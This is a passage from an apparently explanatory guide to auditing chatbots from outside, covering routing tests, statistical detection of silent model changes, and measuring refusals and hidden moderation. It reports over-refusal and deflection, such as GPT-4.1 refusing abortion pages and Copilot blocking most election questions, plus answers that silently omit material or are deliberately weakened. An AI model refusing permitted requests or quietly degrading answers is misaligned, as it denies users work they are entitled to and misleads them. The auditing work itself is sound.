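To find out what causes rerouting, the auditor can send pairs of ordinary prompts that differ in one feature. Both versions should be harmless, because the aim is to learn how often the router catches innocent messages. Possible pairs include:

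| Feature | Plain version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | My sister is moving abroad. What should I write in her card? | My sister is moving abroad and I can't stop crying. What should I write in her card? |
| Medical word | How do I chart my weekly running distances? | How do I chart my weekly blood pressure readings? |
| Security word | Write a function that checks whether a nickname has at least 12 characters. | Write a function that checks whether a password has at least 12 characters. |
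| Conversation length | A gardening question in a new chat | The same question after 20 exchanges about gardening |

The auditor needs many pairs for each feature, on varied subjects, because the result from a single pair might depend on a quirk of its wording. Some pairs should be controls with a neutral change of similar length, such as adding that the sister is travelling by train. If the neutral changes affect routing just as often, the emotional wording is not the explanation.

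The auditor should send the messages in random order and, except when testing conversation length, in new chats. Even in random order, earlier messages can affect how later ones are routed. If a service starts checking everything an account sends after several flags, as OpenAI warned it might in Codex, the changed prompts can cause the plain ones to be rerouted too, which makes the feature being tested seem to have no effect. To deal with this, the auditor can check whether plain prompts are rerouted more often late in the test, or spread the messages over several accounts and days.

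The most useful outcome to record is a label naming the model that answered. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the router diverts only the emotional version in 20, only the plain version in 4, and treats both alike in the other 176. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 24 pairs that differ. If emotion made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance about 0.15 percent of the time. The emotional wording raises the rerouting rate by an estimated 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

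Without labels, the auditor has to rely on latency and style, which are harder to interpret. A smaller model often starts answering sooner and writes faster, but a safety check can add a delay. The delay before the first word and the number of words per second are better measures than total response time, because emotional messages may get longer replies even without rerouting.

A more basic problem with style is that any good model writes differently to someone who is crying, so a difference between the replies to the two versions is not by itself evidence of rerouting. The auditor has to use the API to collect answers to both versions from the claimed model and its likely substitutes, then check which model's answer to the emotional version is most like the app's. Even then, the app's hidden instructions could have made its reply warmer or more cautious.

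It may be cleaner to end both versions with the same short question, such as one about a half-remembered fact from KBF. The auditor can then estimate and compare the routed share for each version. The question must be part of the same message, because a router like ChatGPT's can choose a different model for the next one. It's also worth checking through the API that the emotional wording doesn't change the claimed model's answer. However, the added question makes the message less natural and could itself affect the router.

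Even a well-run test shows only that a feature changes the outcome, not how the router detects that feature. The word "password" might trigger rerouting by itself, or a classifier might be evaluating the whole request.

### Interventions too rare for random sampling

Some interventions affect so few messages that ordinary sampling is hopeless. At the rate of 0.03 percent that thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes for Anthropic's original Fable 5 safeguard, the chance that n random messages include at least one affected message is

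1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997), or about 10,000 messages, the figure given earlier. Collecting them at 50 messages an hour would take more than eight days and yield three affected messages on average. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, instead of just encountering the safeguard, would take about 115,000 messages.

These figures depend on the auditor recognizing an affected answer on sight, but a deliberately weakened answer may look normal. Suppose graders notice half of the weakened answers and wrongly suspect 1 percent of normal ones. Among 10,000 answers, they would flag about 100 normal answers and one or two weakened ones. The auditor could not reliably tell them apart without resending those prompts many times and comparing the answers with a reference.

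The sample would also have to be random across all of the company's traffic, which an outsider can't arrange. Because Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect very few organizations, ten thousand messages about cooking and travel from one account might have no chance of triggering it.

A rough rule is to multiply the number of messages the auditor can send by the smallest share of affected messages they want to detect. If the result is below 3, a random sample will probably be too small, and the auditor should choose prompts close to the suspected trigger. For the Fable 5 safeguard, these could have been harmless coursework questions about how computers divide up the training of a language model. If the safeguard affected 10 percent of such questions, sending 29 would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected question.

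Targeted sampling can establish that a practice exists and estimate how often it affects the chosen kind of message. It can't give the overall prevalence unless the auditor also knows how common such messages are and how often the practice affects other messages. If such messages made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of traffic and the practice affected 10 percent of them, they would add between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The company knows the actual figure, but outsiders would need a representative collection of real conversations to estimate it. Perhaps users could volunteer copies of their own, though volunteers may not be typical users.

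## Detecting silent changes over time

An audit describes a chatbot only as it was on the days of the test. To find out whether the company changes something later, the auditor has to repeat the same probes on a schedule and compare each batch of answers with earlier ones.

The best-known early comparison dates from 2023, when many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 percent. GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime number task. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether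 either model was improving or declining.

The drop in programming scores came from a change in format. The June version put quotation marks around its code, which a chat window needs to display it properly, but the testing website rejected anything that wasn't pure code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 percent in March. The model had not become worse at programming, but it did not follow the instruction to write only code, which could break a customer's software.

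The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had tested only primes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues' revised test, which has equal numbers of primes and composites, still shows the fall from 84 to 51 percent. Both findings can be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while about 95 percent of composites in the tested range have a factor that small. The March version probably identified the easy composites and called everything else prime.

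Other changes were clearly real. GPT-4 answered 98 percent of opinion-survey questions in March and 22 percent in June. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27 percent of questions. Running the same version twice changed only 3 to 7 percent of its answers.

OpenAI offered the two versions under different dates, so these changes were not silent. Detecting an unannounced change requires testing the same model name repeatedly, which becomes expensive. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to standard questions every day and every month. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

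### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cuts the cost by making the request as small as possible. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most probable tokens (APIs that report these return between 5 and 20). Rounding makes the numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, so the auditor collects a batch of replies and later compares it with another batch. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor gives it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average gap between the two batches:

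S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second batch. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first batch and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the second, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and S is 0.2. A permutation test, like the one in model equality testing, then shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

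The researchers tried this on five open-weight models and 58 altered copies of each, some altered only very slightly. They scored each method by the probability that an altered copy looks more different from the original than the original does from itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost per year, hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
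| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could detect even one step of further training on one conversation. The costs are for one answer to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. A comparison requires a batch of answers, so even with hourly requests the auditor may not notice a change until many hours later.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. At each point they compared two neighboring windows of 24 samples. They reported a change only if S was both above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second prevents constant alarms on endpoints that are always erratic.

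The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly sell closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time and only three of the changes. Open-weight models therefore seem to have changed about four times as often, although three changes is a small basis for comparison. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

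The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so these changes are only suspected.

The method works only where an API reports log probabilities, as 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. Providers can also make it more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

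### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does almost as well with text alone. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts after which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

Suppose a model's internal scores for two tokens differ by d. If no other token is in contention, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

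p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50 percent at any temperature. Now suppose the company makes a tiny change to the model that moves the scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises to 50.25 percent, and an auditor would need more than 300,000 answers to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, and a handful of answers is enough.

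The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the API allows and keeps those that get more than one answer, which are called border inputs. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. In each later check, the auditor sends the five prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and calculates the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the reference and its share in the new check. If a prompt used to get two answers equally often and now always gets one of them, the distance is 0.5.

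On altered copies of nine open-weight models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. That price covers a full set of 15 requests every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for log probability tracking. Model equality testing, also at temperature zero, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. One of these changes is listed in the changelog of the provider Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the 53 endpoints were cheap, and hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

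The method won't work in an ordinary chatbot app, mainly because the user can't lower the temperature. Hidden instructions alone might not stop it from working, since the auditor could search for ties with the instructions in place. But if the instructions include the date or notes about the user, the ties could break every day even if the model hasn't changed. Many apps also hide the reasoning the model does before it answers, and the method failed on two endpoints that did the same.

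For apps, a better starting point is a method that needs neither log probabilities nor a low temperature. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) collect 800 very short answers to a fixed set of prompts, convert each answer into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and compare the collection with an earlier one. In trials on models they ran themselves, the next hourly check detected changes of model family, version and server software, as well as quantization, but detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. They tested the method only on APIs. In an app, an auditor with one account could manage at most about one check a day, because 800 messages would take 16 hours at the 50 messages an hour that Wang and colleagues allowed themselves.

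### Keeping false alarms under control

An auditor who tests one endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At the 5 percent significance level, about 438 would raise an alarm even if nothing changed. Over the entire log probability study, that would have meant nearly 19,000 false alarms, and the 37 suspected changes would have been hard to distinguish from them.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing 189 endpoints every hour means 189 × 8,760, or about 1.7 million, tests a year, so to expect only one false alarm a year the auditor needs a significance level of about 0.0000006. By the usual formula, keeping 80 percent power at that level takes only a little over four times as many answers as at the 5 percent level. A permutation test needs far more computation, because a thousand random splits can't establish a p-value much below 0.001, and this level requires at least 1.7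 million. The rule of 12 standard deviations avoids that computation, but nobody knows its true false-alarm rate. The two windows also move forward by only one sample at a time, so tests in successive hours share most of their data, and one unlucky batch can set off several alarms in a row.

Confirmation samples are often a better use of money. The auditor tests every hour at a looser significance level, such as 0.1 percent, and collects a fresh batch of answers only after an alarm. One endpoint would produce about nine false alarms a year, and a second test at 0.1 percent would dismiss nearly all of them. Across 189 endpoints, fewer than two false alarms a year would survive both tests. This calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the old reference answers were unusual by chance, both tests would raise a false alarm for the same reason, so the auditor should set aside some old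 answers for confirmation only.

Chauvin and colleagues used a similar safeguard, counting a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If all the ties were exactly even, five unchanged prompts would reach 0.5 by chance on about one day in a thousand, and hardly ever on four days in a row. However, such a rule misses brief changes, such as a company switching to a cheaper model only on busy afternoons.

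Sequential tests allow an auditor to look at the results after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a kind called testing by betting. The earlier example of a model that begins half its answers with "Sure" shows how it works. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that "Sure" has become more common. Each "Sure" multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. If the model hasn't changed, these bets are fair, and the money does not grow on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that

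P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If the model starts opening 70 percent of its answers with "Sure", the money typically reaches $20 after about 36 answers. To keep the risk at 5 percent across all 189 endpoints, the auditor waits until the money on one of them reaches $3,780, which takes about 100 answers.

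Richter and colleagues trained a neural network on earlier answers to choose the test's bets, and applied the test to models whose safety training they had deliberately undone. The test compared the toxicity of the answers and detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5 percent.

This kind of test is slow to detect a change that comes late. In the "Sure" example, a thousand answers from an unchanged model would leave the auditor with almost nothing, and the auditor would then need about 1,100 answers from the changed model to win back the money and reach $20. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every step, so one always begins when the change does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average but not the chance of ever having one.

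An update to the auditor's own software, or to the gateway that passes on the requests, can look like a change in the chatbot, and statistics alone can't rule this out. To help detect such cases, the auditor sends the same probes through the same software to a control endpoint, a system that should stay the same, ideally a local copy of an open-weight model. If the chatbot and the control both trigger an alarm in the same hour, the auditor should check their own setup first.

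Other providers of the same open-weight model can also serve as controls. Leshin and colleagues compare each provider with all the others combined. In November 2025, they found that nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 detected a change at one provider, DeepInfra, while no check detected a change at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot. Constant alarms probably mean that a provider spreads requests over differently configured machines, not that it keeps replacing the model. Comparing providers can miss an update that all of them adopt at once.

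### What changed, and whether it matters

An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a provider's bug or a new model, hidden instruction, setting or type of hardware. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by requesting a dated version of a model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that a general name such as gpt-4o can move to a new version without notice, while a dated name should not. But even a dated name may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 judged other AI agents. A measure of the judge's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly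 zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. Chance is not a plausible explanation, but a fault in their own software might also produce exactly zero every time, and they had no control endpoint to rule that out.

Different probes can narrow down the cause of a change. If a model's answers to KBF's questions about half-remembered facts change, the most likely explanation is a new model, because those answers tend to stay the same under new prompts and settings. If those answers stay the same but the numbers and colors the model picks most often change, a new instruction or setting is more likely.

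Auditors can also narrow down the cause of a change by measuring how large an effect each possible cause has. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) does this for models that review scientific papers, by changing one thing at a time. Replacing a long system prompt with a single line changed none of Claude Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. Across all the changes to instructions, a given model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 percentage points, while older and newer versions differed by at least 43. A jump of 60 points on this task would therefore suggest a new version rather than a new prompt.

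Many of the changes these methods detect make no difference to users. On one endpoint in the log probability study, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it splits text. By contrast, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes a change large enough to disrupt any research project that relied on the models' predictions. For 18 months, researchers asked GPT models to predict an electrical property of materials, and on 20 November 2024 the typical error shifted by nearly half a unit.

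Richter and colleagues build this distinction into their test. The auditor chooses a tolerance, ε, and the test raises an alarm only if the behavior has changed by more than ε. In the betting version, the auditor divides the winnings from each answer by e^ε, so betting on a small shift is no longer profitable. The behavior has to be something users care about, such as toxicity or translation quality, and not the reply to the letter "x".

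A cheap monitor can also miss important changes. If a company shortens its chatbot's answers at busy times, the first token may stay the same. If it tightens a classifier for biology questions or changes which social topics the chatbot refuses to discuss, the letter "x" will probably never trigger the new rule. The auditor therefore has to include ordinary questions on such subjects in every round, even though they cost more.

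## Measuring refusals and hidden moderation

Once a test includes ordinary questions on sensitive subjects, the auditor has to decide what counts as a refusal. "I can't help with that" is an easy case, but many other replies look like answers while giving the user little or nothing.

### Deciding what to count

The auditor should define the possible outcomes before reading any replies. These six cover most cases:

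| Outcome | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The chatbot declines, or returns an error that cites its rules | "I can't help with that" |
| Partial answer | It answers one part of the question and openly declines another | It explains what a drug does but won't discuss doses |
| Deflection | It neither answers nor declines | Asked about a protest, it recommends official websites |
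| Deleted answer | Text appears on the screen and a notice then replaces it | Three paragraphs vanish |
| Account warning | The company tells the user that a message may have broken its rules | A banner above the chat |
| Omission | The answer looks complete but leaves out important material | A dissident's biography doesn't mention prison |

Counting only explicit refusals can badly understate moderation. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which covers four Chinese models, reports that deflections made up 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese but 2 percent in English.

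A chatbot can fail to answer because it lacks the knowledge or ability, so it is a mistake to treat every failure as moderation. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which audited answers to questions about political figures, the audit software sometimes recorded a refusal when the model had only said that it didn't know the person. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on hand-labeled replies to separate refusals on ethical grounds from cases where the model lacked the ability.

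Researchers can disagree about which replies count as moderated. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements in 13 languages. They distinguished hard moderation, a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which ranges from evasions and long disclaimers to misinformation. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society and Gemini strongly disagreed, they counted the reply as soft moderation because the model would not engage on the user's terms, though others could reasonably call it an answer. The study's own classifier found soft moderation in 54 percent of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT, used as judges, found it in 16 and 17 percent.

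### Checking the coder

A coder is the person or program that sorts replies into categories. The simplest program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports better results from asking a language model whether each reply is a refusal. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a cheaper method that uses phrase matching for obvious cases and a model only for replies that mix refusal language with substantial other text.

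Because refusals are usually rare, even a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate the estimated refusal rate. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 of 5,000 harmless questions, or 2 percent. A coder labeling the answers catches all 100 refusals but also mislabels 2 percent of the 4,900 normal answers as refusals, adding 98 false positives. The measured rate is then 198 of 5,000, or 3.96 percent, nearly double the true rate.

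An auditor who knows the coder's error rates can correct for this. If sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the coder catches, then

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0396 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.02, the correct answer.

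Correcting the refusal rate is difficult because the error rates must be known precisely. If people check 100 normal answers and find two false positives, the real false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent, and the corrected refusal rate could be from 0 to 3.7 percent. Checking 2,000 normal answers and finding 40 false positives narrows the corrected rate to between about 1.3 and 2.6 percent.

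Having people read all 198 flagged replies usually takes less work, and it removes the 98 false positives directly. They then read a random sample of the unflagged replies to look for missed refusals. If they find none in 500, they can be 95 percent confident that the coder missed no more than about 29 refusals among the 4,802 replies it passed. The refusal rate in this set of answers is then between 2 and 2.6 percent, after about 700 readings.

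The sample that people check has to be random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a human check that covered only the first 22 rows of one list. Those rows contained five of the list's seven true positives, so they did not represent the rest of the list.

Researchers often report agreement between coder and humans as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

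In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), software and humans agreed on 94 percent of a random sample, with a very good kappa of 0.88. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when refusals are rare. If 2 percent of replies are refusals, a program that never reports one agrees 98 percent of the time with a human who labels every reply correctly, but its kappa is zero.

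When an auditor compares two channels, coding errors do little harm if they are equally common in both, but errors that are more common in one can create a false gap. *Dual Standards*, the comparison of apps and APIs described earlier, may be an example. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 13 percent of ChatGPT's API answers and 86 percent of its app answers as moderated. Human coders found 58 percent for the API and 60 percent for the app, and for Gemini they found 55 and 57 percent. ChatGPT's app answers were about twice as long as its API answers, so length or style may have affected Claude's classifications. Lipphardt and colleagues had two team members label the answers together, so the human labels also lack an independent check. But the study's evidence that apps are stricter comes mainly from its machine coders.

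The classifier that found 54 percent soft moderation has a different weakness, which lies in its training data. Lipphardt and colleagues trained it largely on replies to 102 sensitive prompts, labeled as moderated, and replies to 102 bland ones, labeled as unmoderated, so a program could do well just by recognizing sensitive subjects. Its 98.7 percent accuracy on test examples of the same kind does not rule this out. But the classifier must have learned more than subject matter, because it flagged only 13 percent of replies from an uncensored model given the same kinds of statements. Two people who checked more than 12,000 classifications also agreed with its label in 91 percent of cases, though they applied the same broad definition.

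### Finding the layer responsible

A refusal can come from the model, which learned it in training, or from a filter around the model. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call these passive and active moderation. An auditor can often tell them apart by sending the same prompt through several channels.

| Result | Most likely source of the refusal |
|---|---|
| A local copy of the weights refuses | The model's training |
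| The local copy answers but the API refuses | A filter or hidden instruction on the company's servers |
| The API answers but the app refuses | The app's hidden instructions, router or filters |

Each comparison needs many repetitions because a model may refuse a borderline prompt only half the time. The model versions also have to match, which an outsider can't always confirm.

DeepSeek suits this method because it publishes its weights. In their detailed results, Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 26.8 percent of replies through DeepSeek's API and 23.2 percent from a local copy. Hard moderation occurred in 3.5 percent through the API and 4 percent from the local copy. (In their abstract, they report a higher soft rate for the local copy, which contradicts these figures.) Most of the moderation therefore seems to be in the weights. But on statements about religion in China,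 the API moderated 41 percent and the local copy about 24 percent, so DeepSeek may add a filter for particular subjects.

Some companies also offer their filters as a separate service, called a moderation endpoint. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google directly on real therapy sessions. Such tests show what a filter would flag, but not how a chatbot would respond to the flag.

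A refusal that comes as an error code, or in the same canned sentence every time, suggests a filter. Speed is harder to interpret, because shorter replies also take less time. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that companies filter early, because moderated replies took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for other replies. But the moderated replies were also less than half as long, which is enough to explain the difference.

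The most direct evidence comes from the data that a chatbot sends to the user's browser. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran each five times. They recorded the traffic and found blocks when the question arrived, during the web search and while the chatbot was producing its answer. Blocks on questions were very consistent across runs, but blocks on answers were much less so, probably because the wording of the answer changes each time. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it. The model had clearly not refused in those cases, but an auditor who saved only the final screen would have recorded an ordinary refusal and perhaps attributed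 it to the model.

### Social issues: AI Watchman

AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, counts refusals on a wide range of subjects over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and matched these 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, AI Watchman sent each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek after the words "repeat after me:". It also translated the pages into Chinese for DeepSeek, and ran the originals through OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week.

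Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of pages, DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4 percent, mostly for violence, including pages about television police dramas.

GPT-4.1 appears to refuse three times as often as GPT-5, but about 70 percent of its refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Excluding these refusals, each model refused slightly more than 1 percent of pages. An auditor should report the rate with and without these refusals, because length may not be the real reason for them. GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat, but it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

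Dai and colleagues also found two sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. Each topic has at most ten pages, so this is at most four more refusals. GPT-4.1 also refused 173 pages in some rounds but not in others. With that much fluctuation across more than 400 topics, a few large jumps could happen by chance.

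The evidence on abortion is stronger. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages in that category rose from zero to 20 percent. The refusals came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and cited procedural details and dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent. The researchers then sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and in the other 12 runs it avoided the task without explicitly refusing. It never refused a control page, "Skilled worker".

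It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any earlier round. If its refusal rate had always been 75 percent, the chance of it not refusing the page three rounds in a row would have been less than 2 percent. This supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals probably increased.

Timing alone can't show that OpenAI made a policy decision, though the dates fit a political explanation in both cases. Ceasefire negotiations between Israel and Hamas were in the news in late August, and on 3 September Texas legislators passed a bill that let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. But a monitor that follows 52 categories will record many jumps, and an auditor can nearly always find a political event to match them. An update made for unrelated reasons could also have moved these pages across a threshold. GPT-5 and the moderation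 endpoint did not become stricter about Israel, which is some evidence against a company-wide policy. Timing would be better evidence if the auditor predicted which pages an upcoming event was likely to affect.

It is also unclear how well a model's refusals to repeat encyclopedia pages predict its refusals to answer real questions. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat 19,000 characters, the median length of these pages, and the model might object to the length or cite copyright, which it would not do with a question. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" because the page contained derogatory stereotypes, but offered a neutral summary. It would probably have answered normally if asked what an ethnic stereotype is. The task could also miss moderation of personal requests, such as a question about someone's own pregnancy. An auditor could test how well the task predicts refusals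 by writing several ordinary questions about each page in a random sample and checking whether the model refuses those questions more often when it refuses to repeat the page.

### Elections: the same question in ten languages

In 2024, some companies blocked their chatbots from discussing elections at all. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* (2024) was an early audit of this practice, which Stanusch and colleagues later expanded. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the American presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages and sent each version to Microsoft's Copilot twice, 2,000 queries in all.

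Copilot blocked 93 percent of questions about the European election in English and 23 percent in Greek. It blocked 96 percent of questions about the American election in English and 20 percent in German. These differences are much too large to be due to chance. They also don't simply follow the number of speakers, because Copilot blocked questions in Polish more often than in German, which has more speakers.

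Copilot blocked 45 percent of Dutch-language questions about the American election but only 25 percent of matching questions about the European one. This comparison used just 20 pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence by itself. A separate Dutch-language test that changed only the election-related keywords found a similar gap, 74 percent against 39 percent.

In a smaller manual test in five languages, Google's Gemini answered only 2 percent of election questions, while ChatGPT answered nearly all of them. But ChatGPT made errors, such as stating that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. Stanusch and colleagues preferred Gemini's strictness because a blocked question doesn't misinform anyone, though someone who needs to know where to vote might disagree. Judging which chatbot is the better source requires measuring how accurate the answers are, as well as how often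 each chatbot refuses.

Three months later, the researchers sent 50 of the European questions to Copilot again. Copilot now blocked 30 percent in English, down from 90, and 28 percent in Polish, down from 80. It also blocked roughly 30 percent in Dutch and Romanian. Microsoft had therefore nearly eliminated the differences between these languages, mainly by blocking less in English and Polish. The researchers noticed the change only by chance.

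Chatbots can be more restricted in other languages than in English. The 15 models studied by Lipphardt and colleagues moderated 34 percent of prompts in Zulu, 28 percent in German and 22 percent in Portuguese. Copilot's election filter probably worked best in English, but models may moderate more heavily in languages that are less common in their training data.

### Political censorship in Chinese and Western models

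In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

These figures offer a rough check on AI Watchman's method. DeepSeek refused to repeat 30.5 percent of the Chinese-language pages on sensitive Chinese topics, close to the 36 percent of real questions it refused. The versions and topics differed, but the repetition task seems to detect this kind of censorship.

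Chinese regulations require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before releasing a public chatbot. Pan and Xu think these rules are an important cause of the gap, and they tested other explanations. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the differences between Chinese and American models were larger, which suggests that Chinese training data doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the regulations took effect, although one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their observational study can't establish the cause.

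Training data can produce answers that look like the result of a moderation rule. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on censored text. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when the question is in Chinese. A Western company's chatbot could therefore repeat a government's preferred view even if the company has no rule about it.

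*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* is a study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers asked models for flyers and poems critical of various governments. According to Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech* (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Anthropic might have a rule about countries where such a pamphlet is dangerous or illegal, or Claude might have learned the pattern from its training text without anyone intending it.

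### Answers that leave something out

Omission is much harder to measure than refusal because it has no typical phrases to search for, and readers can't notice a missing fact unless they already know it. A fact may also be missing only because the model never learned it or the answer was brief.

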